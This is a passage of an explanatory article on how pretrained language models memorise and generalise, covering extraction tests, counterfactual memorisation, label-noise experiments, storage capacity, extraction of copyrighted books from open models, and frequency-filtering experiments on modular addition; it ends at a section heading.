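# Memorisation and generalisation in pretrained language models, and whether suppressing memorisation reveals hidden abilities

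## What do memorisation, generalisation and latent generalisation mean?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can recite some of those documents word for word, including software licences and passages from novels, and researchers call this memorisation. It can also solve problems that appear nowhere in the documents, which they call generalisation. The same set of numbers inside the network produces both, which raises the question of whether memorised material, especially memorised errors, can hide a more general ability, and whether removing it would reveal that ability. These terms have several competing definitions, and the answer can change with the definition.

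### How the models work

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model so that the real next token becomes more probable. In the formal version, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out, training lowers the average over the training text of

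$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. This stage is pretraining. Its appeal is breadth: as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, many specific tasks then need only an adaptation of the general model. The formula makes no distinction between a correct prediction that comes from a rule and one that comes from a stored copy of the passage. Both lower the error.

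Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. At every token position the network keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Attention brings in information from the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) processes each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). They also do much of the fact retrieval, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. They are therefore an obvious place to look for memorised material, although the architecture does not dedicate them to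 storing it.

Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and they stay the same for every input afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes from one input. Editing a weight can change the response to any later prompt, whereas changing an activation affects only the current run.

A probe is a common tool for finding out what a network's activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers, encode. A researcher runs many inputs through the trained network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from them, without changing the network. If the classifier also succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form, but the rest of the network may not use it.

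### Two ways to define memorisation

Verbatim memorisation is memorisation that shows up when a model recites its training text, and the standard test checks for this. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a string as extractable if the model produces it when prompted with text that precedes it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of a training passage, prompt the model with the first 50, and compare the 50 it generates next with the real ones.

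Requiring an exact match is a strict test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *How much more extraction risk do we find*. Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, continued the sentence about careless people correctly except for the last punctuation mark, which was an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The passage fails the test, even though the model gave the true ending a probability of 0.1431, just below the 0.1477 it gave the version it generated. Looser tests therefore allow a few edits or measure the probability of the real continuation directly.

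The test can also count text as memorised when a model could complete it without ever having seen it. Carlini and colleagues ran their prompts through GPT-2, a model with different training data, and it completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a similarly sized model that had trained on the passages. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected passages that it could complete, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Near-duplicates had survived the filter, and some of the passages were simple patterns such as counting. When the filter also removed partial matches, the retrained model completed only about 1%.

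Longer continuations and a proper control group deal with much of this problem. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, which they set from the later passages, was 1.84%. Predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation, so a short match on its own is weak evidence. With 50-token continuations, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

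A different definition drops recitation altogether and measures how much the model's performance on an example depends on having trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write this as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)].$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that this model predicts correctly. The experiment used 400 small models per dataset, each trained on a random quarter of the examples, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that accuracy on it was 65 percentage points higher for models that had seen it. A stock-options report written from a template scored under 0.04, because models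 that had not seen it learned almost as much from near-copies.

The two definitions differ most on common text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a small OLMo model successfully completed many sequences, with licences and other boilerplate prominent among them. A model can easily recite a licence that occurs thousands of times in its training data, but deleting one copy would make little difference, so the licence's counterfactual score is close to zero. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. They compared the probability of a continuation after its real opening with its probability after unrelated openings. By that measure, 55% to 90% of the sequences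 that the usual test labels as memorised were statistically common ones. The counterfactual score is the better definition, but it requires training many models, which is impractical when the models are large, so most studies of large models use recitation.

Both tests are meant to detect memorisation, which means storing information about particular training examples that does not follow from a pattern shared with other examples. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data.

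### Why random labels give the cleanest separation

Memorisation and generalisation can rarely be sharply separated in ordinary text, because most sentences are partly predictable. Researchers can separate them with label noise, which means deliberately replacing some of the training answers with wrong ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When every label is random, there is no relation between pictures and labels to learn, so a network can reproduce a label only by storing it for that picture. Their Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network scored 85.75% on new pictures.

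Partial noise is more useful for this question. The networks fitted the whole training set at every noise level, while accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the noise grew. So a network can learn the remaining signal and store the exceptions at the same time. The experimenter also knows which training labels are false, and can therefore tell whether the network has memorised a picture's false label or follows a general pattern and gives the true one. Noisy memorisation means storing wrong, random or accidental associations like these false labels. Memorising correct information, such as a phone number, is not noisy memorisation.

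A network can only memorise the link between a picture and its random label, but it can still learn other things from the pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on entirely random labels pick up properties of the pictures, which sometimes help in later training on real labels.

### Latent generalisation and masking

When a network that has fitted many false labels does badly on new cases, training may have spoiled the internal representations in every layer, or some layer may still hold the information needed for a correct answer while the remaining steps produce a wrong one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) gives definitions that make this difference measurable.

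They cut the network in two at a hidden layer, meaning any layer between input and output. The lower part, $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into activations $\phi(x)$. The upper part turns those activations into the network's answer, $h(x)$. A probe $h^{\mathrm{lat}}$ takes the same activations and gives an answer of its own. For $m$ test items with true labels $y_i$, the two accuracies are

$$\widehat{\mathcal A}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{h(x_i)=y_i\},\qquad \widehat{\mathcal A}_{\mathrm{lat}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{h^{\mathrm{lat}}(\phi(x_i))=y_i\},$$

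where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Ketha and Ramaswamy call $\widehat{\mathcal A}$ model generalisation and $\widehat{\mathcal A}_{\mathrm{lat}}$ the latent generalisation of that layer. The interesting case is the one where the probe scores higher: the network's internals then support an ability that its ordinary output does not show. They build the probe from the same corrupted labels that the network trained on, so it has no access to better answers.

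Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures in ten classes. The whole network classifies 400 correctly (40%), and a probe on its last hidden layer classifies 700 correctly (70%), a gap of 30 percentage points. The probe is then right and the network wrong on at least 300 pictures, and on as many as 600 if their correct answers overlap as little as possible. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports an even larger gap in one heavily corrupted network, which scored 34% on handwritten digits while probes on its later layers passed 80%.

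The probe itself may account for part of the 70%. The 2026 paper found that some probes score well above chance even on an untrained network with random weights, so the fair baseline is the same probe on such a network or on the raw input. The network's final step is little more than a linear classifier, so if a linear probe succeeds on the last hidden layer, the network could have produced the same result with different final weights. All these networks were image classifiers, and Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers.

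Some papers use "latent generalisation" in another sense. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) defines it as the ability to deduce what learned facts imply. For example, a model trained on "dogs are a type of mammal" might infer that mammals include dogs. This differs from having a hidden answer that a probe can recover.

Masking occurs when a memorised association overrides a correct result that the network also computes, or could compute. For example, the probe might classify a handwritten 3 correctly while the network labels it an 8, because similar training images were mislabelled as 8s. A gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's is not enough to show masking, since a badly fitted final step in the network could produce the same gap without any particular memory causing it.

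### Where facts belong

"Paris is the capital of France" is hard to classify as either memorisation or generalisation. The model has to store this fact, because it can't be worked out from a rule or from the capitals of other countries. But the fact appears in many documents and wordings, and removing any one document would barely change the model's answer, so its counterfactual score is near zero. The recitation test doesn't settle the question either, because completing "Paris is the capital of" takes only about one token.

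Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reserve "memorisation" for near-exact retrieval that typically works only while the wording stays close to the original, and use "comprehension" for factual associations that survive paraphrase. A model that could complete only one fixed sentence about Paris would be close to pure memorisation. One that also answers an unfamiliar rewording has learned the fact in a more general form, though it still could not have derived it. The reversal curse, in which a model recalls a fact in one direction but not the other, shows that there are many intermediate cases. The distinction matters for attempts to remove memorisation, because erasing stored associations may also erase useful facts.

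### Four separate claims

The argument from "the model has memorised a lot" to "the model would be better without it" involves four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Coexistence means that one network contains both memorised material and a general ability. To show this, researchers need a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that reproduces particular training examples and also succeeds on new cases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a stronger form of coexistence. Its language models had memorised wrong answers to four-digit additions, but still computed the intermediate results of the sum while giving the memorised answer.

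Showing that memorisation masks an ability requires evidence from the items the model gets wrong. On those items, the correct result must be recoverable from the network, and weakening the memorised association must correct the output when an equally large random disturbance does not. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes something similar for balanced parentheses, where faulty mechanisms in language models overshadow sound ones. Finding both memorisation and generalisation in a model is not enough to show masking. *Reason to Rote* concludes that memorised noise builds on the reasoning mechanisms rather than overriding them.

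Separability is the claim that an intervention can change memorisation without changing the general ability. Testing this requires measuring both after the same intervention. Recitation or fitted noise should drop, while accuracy on new cases should hold. The addition experiments suggest that two abilities may not be fully separable if they share mechanisms, since disturbing the reasoning steps also damaged recall of the memorised answers.

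Improvement on removal is a stronger claim than clean separation, which could leave performance unchanged. It requires the edited model to beat the original on new cases that played no part in choosing the edit. Even that would not establish masking, because an edit can raise a score in other ways, such as by shifting the model towards an answer that is common in the test. In the example above, suppose an edit raised the network's accuracy from 40% to 65%. Masking would be a plausible explanation if the probe had already classified most of the newly correct pictures correctly before the edit, and if a random edit of the same size had no such effect.

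## How much do pretrained language models memorise, and which skills depend on it?

The claim that memorisation and generalisation coexist is the easiest of these to check in real models, because researchers can measure how much text a model has stored. Some measure the total number of bits the weights can hold, and others measure how much of a particular novel a model can reproduce. Determining whether skills such as translation or answering factual questions depend on stored text is much harder, and the evidence is more limited than the headline results suggest.

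### How many bits fit into a parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage capacity by training models on random strings. A model can only store such strings, just as it can only store random labels. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 equally likely options. One token therefore carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information, and one string carries 704 bits.

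The measurement relies on a link between prediction and compression. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to encode a string $x$ to which the model gives probability $p(x)$. For $N$ strings of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the amount memorised is the saving:

$$\text{bits memorised} = NS\log_2 V-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Encoding each string takes 704 bits with a model that has learned nothing, so a model that predicts every token with near certainty saves almost all of those bits.

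Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The total saving rose with the size of the set and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 complete strings. The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. The paper's headline figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

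The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels in its own very small transformers and got 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate of about 2, which came from invented facts instead of random strings. In all these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter could easily differ by a factor of two or more for another architecture or kind of data.

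### What happens when the data no longer fit

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with deduplicated web text. To subtract the general patterns that text contains, they compared the trained model with a reference model that had learned from far more text. They counted only the bits by which the trained model predicted a passage better than the reference model did, and called this unintended memorisation.

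When the training set was small enough to fit within the models' capacity, they stored it passage by passage. As its size approached capacity, performance on new text got worse. Once it exceeded capacity, performance on new text improved quickly and unintended memorisation fell. This worsening followed by improvement is called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest one theory, which they did not test separately, that a model with no room left for individual passages has to store what they share, which is generalisation.

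Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on passages the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that all the remaining successes came from generalisation.

The training schedule was unusual, though. It ran for a million steps with 2,048 strings each, so every string in a set of 100,000 was used about 20,000 times. Large models are trained on most of their pretraining text only a few times, so the sharp turn at capacity may look quite different for them.

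Every current large model is far past that point. At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters would hold about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas Morris and colleagues estimate that the training text of one such model takes up about 7,000 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 20 million parameters. Their results on membership inference, the task of guessing whether a passage was in the training data, support the same conclusion. Their fitted formula predicts that for an average passage and a model of modern proportions, a guess based on the model's error would do no better than chance.

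But we can't tell from a model's capacity which passages it has memorised. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, about a quarter of a megabyte, so a model with several gigabytes of capacity could store many books of that length if training led it to memorise them.

### Some books whole, most hardly at all

Training leads models to memorise some books more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

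They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They kept the usual 50-token prompt but computed the probability of the exact next 50 tokens instead of checking one greedy continuation. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole continuation, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. A window counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. The coverage of a book is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable continuation.

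For Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The model also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage was very low for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta with other authors. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
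|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Cooper and colleagues then extracted a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output using beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations at each step and finally selects the most probable. The only other text they supplied from the book was the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped generating. The copy scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the book.

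Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of Books3 passages, as one would expect of a collection consisting mostly of books that few people quote. This average is nearly useless for predicting how much of a given text the model has memorised. An average over the 200 books would not be representative, because half of them were hand-picked.

Size alone does not explain why some models memorise more than others. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Repetition across the web probably explains part of the difference between books. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites quote.

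The hits on older books reflect memorisation rather than a general ability to guess prose. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on a novel published after Llama 3.1's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every continuation in it had a probability less than a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

### What exact matching misses

The calculation is much harder if it allows small differences, such as a wrong punctuation mark in the *Gatsby* sentence about careless people, because a 50-token continuation has more than $10^{12}$ variants with just two tokens changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) instead used beam search to collect the most probable continuations, kept those within five token edits of the real text, and added up their probabilities.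 The sum is a lower bound because the search can miss some variants.

In tests of OLMo 2 32B, the usual method flagged 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages as memorised. Allowing five edits raised this to 1.62%. Using probabilities as well as allowing edits raised it to 2.57%, about four times the usual figure, while the rate for articles written after the training cutoff stayed near zero.

The undercount grows with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, the relaxed test found 76 memorised passages in Llama 2 7B that the exact test had missed, and 1,606 in the 70B version. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero under the sampling rule, which allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. In one of the newly found passages, the model put a space after a dash where the book has none. Some of these differences may come from different editions of the novel in the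 training data.

Models also memorise passages that are far too improbable for anyone to extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested how improbable a passage can be and still show signs of memorisation. They paired each of four older books with a recent one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They removed quotations of older works from the recent book, then used the probability of its most probable remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation in the older book. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds fell between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. A passage just above the highest threshold would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to become likely to appear.

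A threshold based on a single control book is rough and has no known error rate. However, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeded the threshold after it was raised by a factor of 100,000, so the finding doesn't depend on borderline passages. The finding matters for any attempt to suppress memorisation, because a model that no longer reproduces a passage may still have most of it stored in its weights.

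### Which skills follow the frequency of text

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with counts of phrases in the training data to find out whether useful skills, as well as recitation, draw on memorised text. It mainly used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, the dataset of about 207 billion tokens used to train those models.

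The method starts from n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. From each task's questions and reference answers, Wang and colleagues drew pairs of n-grams with similar meanings, one from the input and one from the output. For translation, a pair would be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. They then counted how often the two occurred in the same document of the Pile, and turned the counts into a probability:

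$$P(s^y\mid s^x)=\frac{C(s^x,s^y)}{C(s^x)}.$$

Here $C(s^x,s^y)$ is the count for the pair and $C(s^x)$ is the count for the input phrase alone. If an input phrase occurred 1,000 times, 200 of them with its paired phrase, the probability would be 0.2. The two phrases can be far apart in the document, so the method can capture links between questions and answers as well as stock wording.

Finally, they ranked the pairs by this probability, ranked them again by the probability the language model gave to the output phrase, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They call a high correlation distributional memorisation. This is a much looser sense of memorisation than storing a particular passage, and it would include facts that appear in thousands of documents.

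The tasks gave different results:

- On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-word phrases, and it rose with model size.
- On the knowledge questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it was above 0.25 but fell as the models grew. The reasoning questions in the same exam generally showed a weaker link.
- On translation from and into European languages there was no significant correlation. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the Pile.
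- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no significant correlation either.

Wang and colleagues conclude that factual recall depends more on memorisation, while translation and reasoning depend more on generalisation. This is plausible for factual questions, and two further checks support it. They estimated the influence of individual documents by comparing how a document and a test question would each change the model's weights, and found the largest influence for TriviaQA and the smallest for translation. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to be more or less similar to the training data. Pythia 12B scored 28.7% on TriviaQA with the more similar wording and 23.2% with the less similar wording.

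The result for reasoning is much weaker. Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the correlation was based mostly on failed reasoning. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that writes nonsense also counts as generalising, because nonsense doesn't follow the corpus. Rewriting the instructions made almost no difference here. Pythia 12B scored 2.7% with the closer wording and 2.8% with the other. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the MMLU result is also open to doubt. They attribute the falling correlation to rare knowledge, which they say larger models reach by generalising, but according to a well-known argument, rare cases are the ones a model has to memorise.

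### Newer maps from skills to training text

Open developers now publish training data for models much stronger than Pythia. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, studied one of these, OLMo 3 7B. They sampled 5.7 million of its training documents and sorted them into 576 groups by topic and format (24 of each). They then used the model's gradients to estimate how much each group helped or hurt its performance on four benchmarks. Estimates for single documents were too noisy to use, so they worked with groups.

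Performance on SocialIQA, a benchmark of questions about social situations, depended on different groups of text than did performance on the other three benchmarks, which test science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Literature and writing about social life helped on SocialIQA but hurt on the others, where technical documentation helped most. The influence of the text groups on SocialIQA correlated with their influence on each of the other benchmarks at no more than 0.22, whereas correlations among the other three were 0.53 or higher. The contrast between social and scientific material was also sharper for reasoning than for knowledge.

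Matlin and colleagues tested the map by training the model to do badly on the documents with the highest estimated influence for a benchmark, so that it forgot them. They compared the damage to its benchmark score with the damage from forgetting random documents on the same topic. For SocialIQA, forgetting the targeted documents clearly did more damage. The effect was weak for science knowledge and absent for social-science knowledge, and for science reasoning, forgetting the random documents did slightly more damage. The map therefore has causal support for one of the four benchmarks. When they repeated the work on two other open models, forgetting was again selective, but the map was different.

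Attribution can also start from a component inside the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training text behind induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. In OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the most influential samples included repeated phrase templates, tables of monthly values, and fragments of web-page code. These are selected examples without a statistical test, but they suggest that a model could learn a reusable skill from the structure of a text even when its exact wording is not worth memorising. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related claim in its title.

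None of this attribution work separates memorisation from generalisation by itself. Training on literature may help a model with SocialIQA because the model stored particular scenes, or because thousands of scenes taught it how people tend to react. In either case, those documents would have high influence, and forgetting them would hurt the model's performance.

### Was a given answer recalled?

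A model can contain all of *Harry Potter* and still work out a sum, so storing whole books doesn't show that it looks up its other answers too. Morris and colleagues make this point with the question "What is $2^{100}$?" A model could have stored the 31-digit answer or computed it, and the output would be the same. Knowing how much other text is stored in the weights doesn't help us tell which it did.

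Even a long match between a model's output and its training data can be misleading evidence of memorisation. In an extreme example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a chat version of OLMo 2 32B was asked to repeat passages, and it repeated training passages and unseen passages equally well because the text was in the prompt. A more realistic example is a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues also got it to work for something a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model's training had ended.

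Morris and colleagues infer from cases like these that generating a string does not necessarily prove memorisation. Cooper and colleagues agree that generation alone proves nothing, but reject the further conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence. They propose using unseen text as a control, as in their Wikipedia tests. The two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates and found that, with large datasets, models recited training text no more often than unseen text. Real training data, by contrast, repeat popular books and famous quotations.

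Comparison with unseen text suggests that matching a model's output to its training data reveals less about memorisation when the output is short. In the Wikipedia tests, 10-token continuations gave many more matches than 50-token ones. But after Cooper and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass, the excess for training passages was 1.06% at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. Answering trivia questions seems to be the skill that depends most on memorisation, but the answers are often just one or two words, so matching them reveals the least about whether the model memorised them.

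Higher accuracy on frequent items doesn't by itself show that a model has memorised them. Suppose a model multiplies common numbers such as 24 more accurately than rare ones such as 67. It may have stored the products, or it may apply the general procedure more reliably to numbers it has seen often. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with phrase counts on all four tasks in the larger models, and they acknowledge that better generalisation from more relevant data could produce the same curves. Their correlations between phrase counts and the model's probabilities narrow the possibilities, but a model that had learned a subject well from common material would also tend to give common answers a high probability.

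To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test a model on questions whose answers were not in its training data. One could ask it to multiply common numbers where that particular multiplication never appears in the corpus, or train a second model without the documents that state an answer but with the rest of the material on the subject. If the model is still accurate, it did not need the stored answer. Among studies of large open models, the forgetting experiments by Matlin and colleagues come closest to this test, but they remove documents by estimated influence, which removes general lessons along with particular answers.

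Suppressing memorisation may still damage a skill that correlates only weakly with training-data frequency, because the skill may share weights with recitation without using any recited text. A weight edit aimed at recitation can damage arithmetic as well as factual recall.

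## Does a network that has memorised wrong answers still hold the right rule?

Researchers can train small networks with label noise to check whether the right rule survives when a network memorises wrong answers. The rule could survive in two ways. On a problem with a memorised wrong answer, the network might still compute the correct answer internally before giving the wrong one. On new problems, it has no wrong answer to recall, but memorised material might still interfere, making the network less accurate than its internal computation would otherwise allow. Researchers have found examples of both, and the second effect varies enormously between networks.

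### Addition modulo 113

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied addition modulo 113, where counting restarts from 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, used 20% for validation and tested on the other 30%. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones.

Even when 80% of the answers are wrong, the rule is by far the most consistent pattern in the data. About 1,280 training pairs still have the right answer. The other 5,100 are spread across 112 possible errors (one too high, two too high and so on), so each error occurs only about 46 times.

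The main networks had one hidden layer with up to 4,097 neurons. Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights: $u$ has one for every possible first number, $v$ one for every possible second number, and $w$ one for every possible answer. Given the numbers $a$ and $b$, the network scores each answer $c$ as

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{m} w_{m,c}\,\phi(u_{m,a}+v_{m,b})+\mu_c$$

and gives the answer with the highest score. Here $m$ runs over the neurons, $\mu_c$ is a constant, and $\phi$ is the activation function, which was usually ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0.

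Mathematicians have an exact solution for networks that use squaring, $\phi(z)=z^2$, instead of ReLU. Each list of weights in it is a wave:

$$u_a=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\alpha\Big),\quad v_b=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\beta\Big),\quad w_c=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113}+\gamma\Big),\quad \alpha+\beta=\gamma.$$

The frequency $\omega$ is the number of full cycles the wave makes over the 113 numbers, and the phases $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ shift it sideways.

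Take a neuron with frequency 5 and phases 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5, and call the three angles in the formulas $A$, $B$ and $C$. Squaring the sum of the two inputs gives

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=\cos^2\!A+\cos^2\!B+\cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B).$$

Multiplying the last term by $\cos C$ gives $\tfrac12\cos(A+B-C)+\tfrac12\cos(A+B+C)$. Since 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5, the phases cancel in the first half of this, which leaves

$$\tfrac12\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 5\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big).$$

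This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. For 100 + 50, the neuron adds 0.50 to the score of the correct answer, 37, and 0.48 to the score of 38, so one neuron barely separates neighbouring answers. Neurons with other frequencies also peak at 37, but they give different scores to the other answers. If all 56 possible frequencies contribute equally, the contributions add up to 28 for 37 and −0.25 for every other answer. The remaining terms depend on the individual phases and cancel out over many neurons.

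### Filtering out the memorised answers

In a trained ReLU network, the lists of weights are only roughly wave-shaped. Liu and Lu guessed that the main wave in each neuron carries the rule and that the irregularities carry the false answers. This makes sense, because an exception such as "100 + 50 = 12" applies to one pair only, and a single smooth wave can't single out one pair. They tested the idea with frequency filtering:

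1. Take a neuron's list $w$ and apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the 113 weights as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. Find the strongest wave in $w$. In the example above, it would be the one with 5 cycles.
3. Keep only the wave of that frequency in $u$, $v$ and $w$, with the phases it acquired in training, and delete the rest.
4. Do the same for every neuron, then test the filtered network without any more training.

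At 80% noise, the unfiltered ReLU networks appeared not to have learned addition, but the filtered ones had near-perfect accuracy on new pairs. Liu and Lu also built a network from the deleted parts. It still reproduced many of the false answers and did poorly on new pairs.

They then tried a similar filter on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. The gain was smaller:

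| Transformer's accuracy on | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with correct answers | 100% | 98.1% |
| Training pairs with false answers (reproducing the false answer) | 100% | 36.8% |
| New pairs | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The filter forces every neuron into the shape of the known solution, but it doesn't supply the whole rule, because the answers are right only if $\alpha+\beta=\gamma$ and the filter doesn't set these phases. In an untrained network the phases would be unrelated, so filtering would produce peaks at arbitrary answers. Liu and Lu found that the phases in their trained networks roughly obeyed the equation, though less closely as noise increased.

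In a second check, the researchers used no filter and instead replaced ReLU with the squaring function after training, without changing the weights. Accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or rose, and the network reproduced fewer false answers. This is good evidence that training had put the rule into the weights. However, filtering also improved networks trained without any false answers, so some of its benefit does not come from suppressing memorised false answers.

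### Separating the parts without knowing the rule

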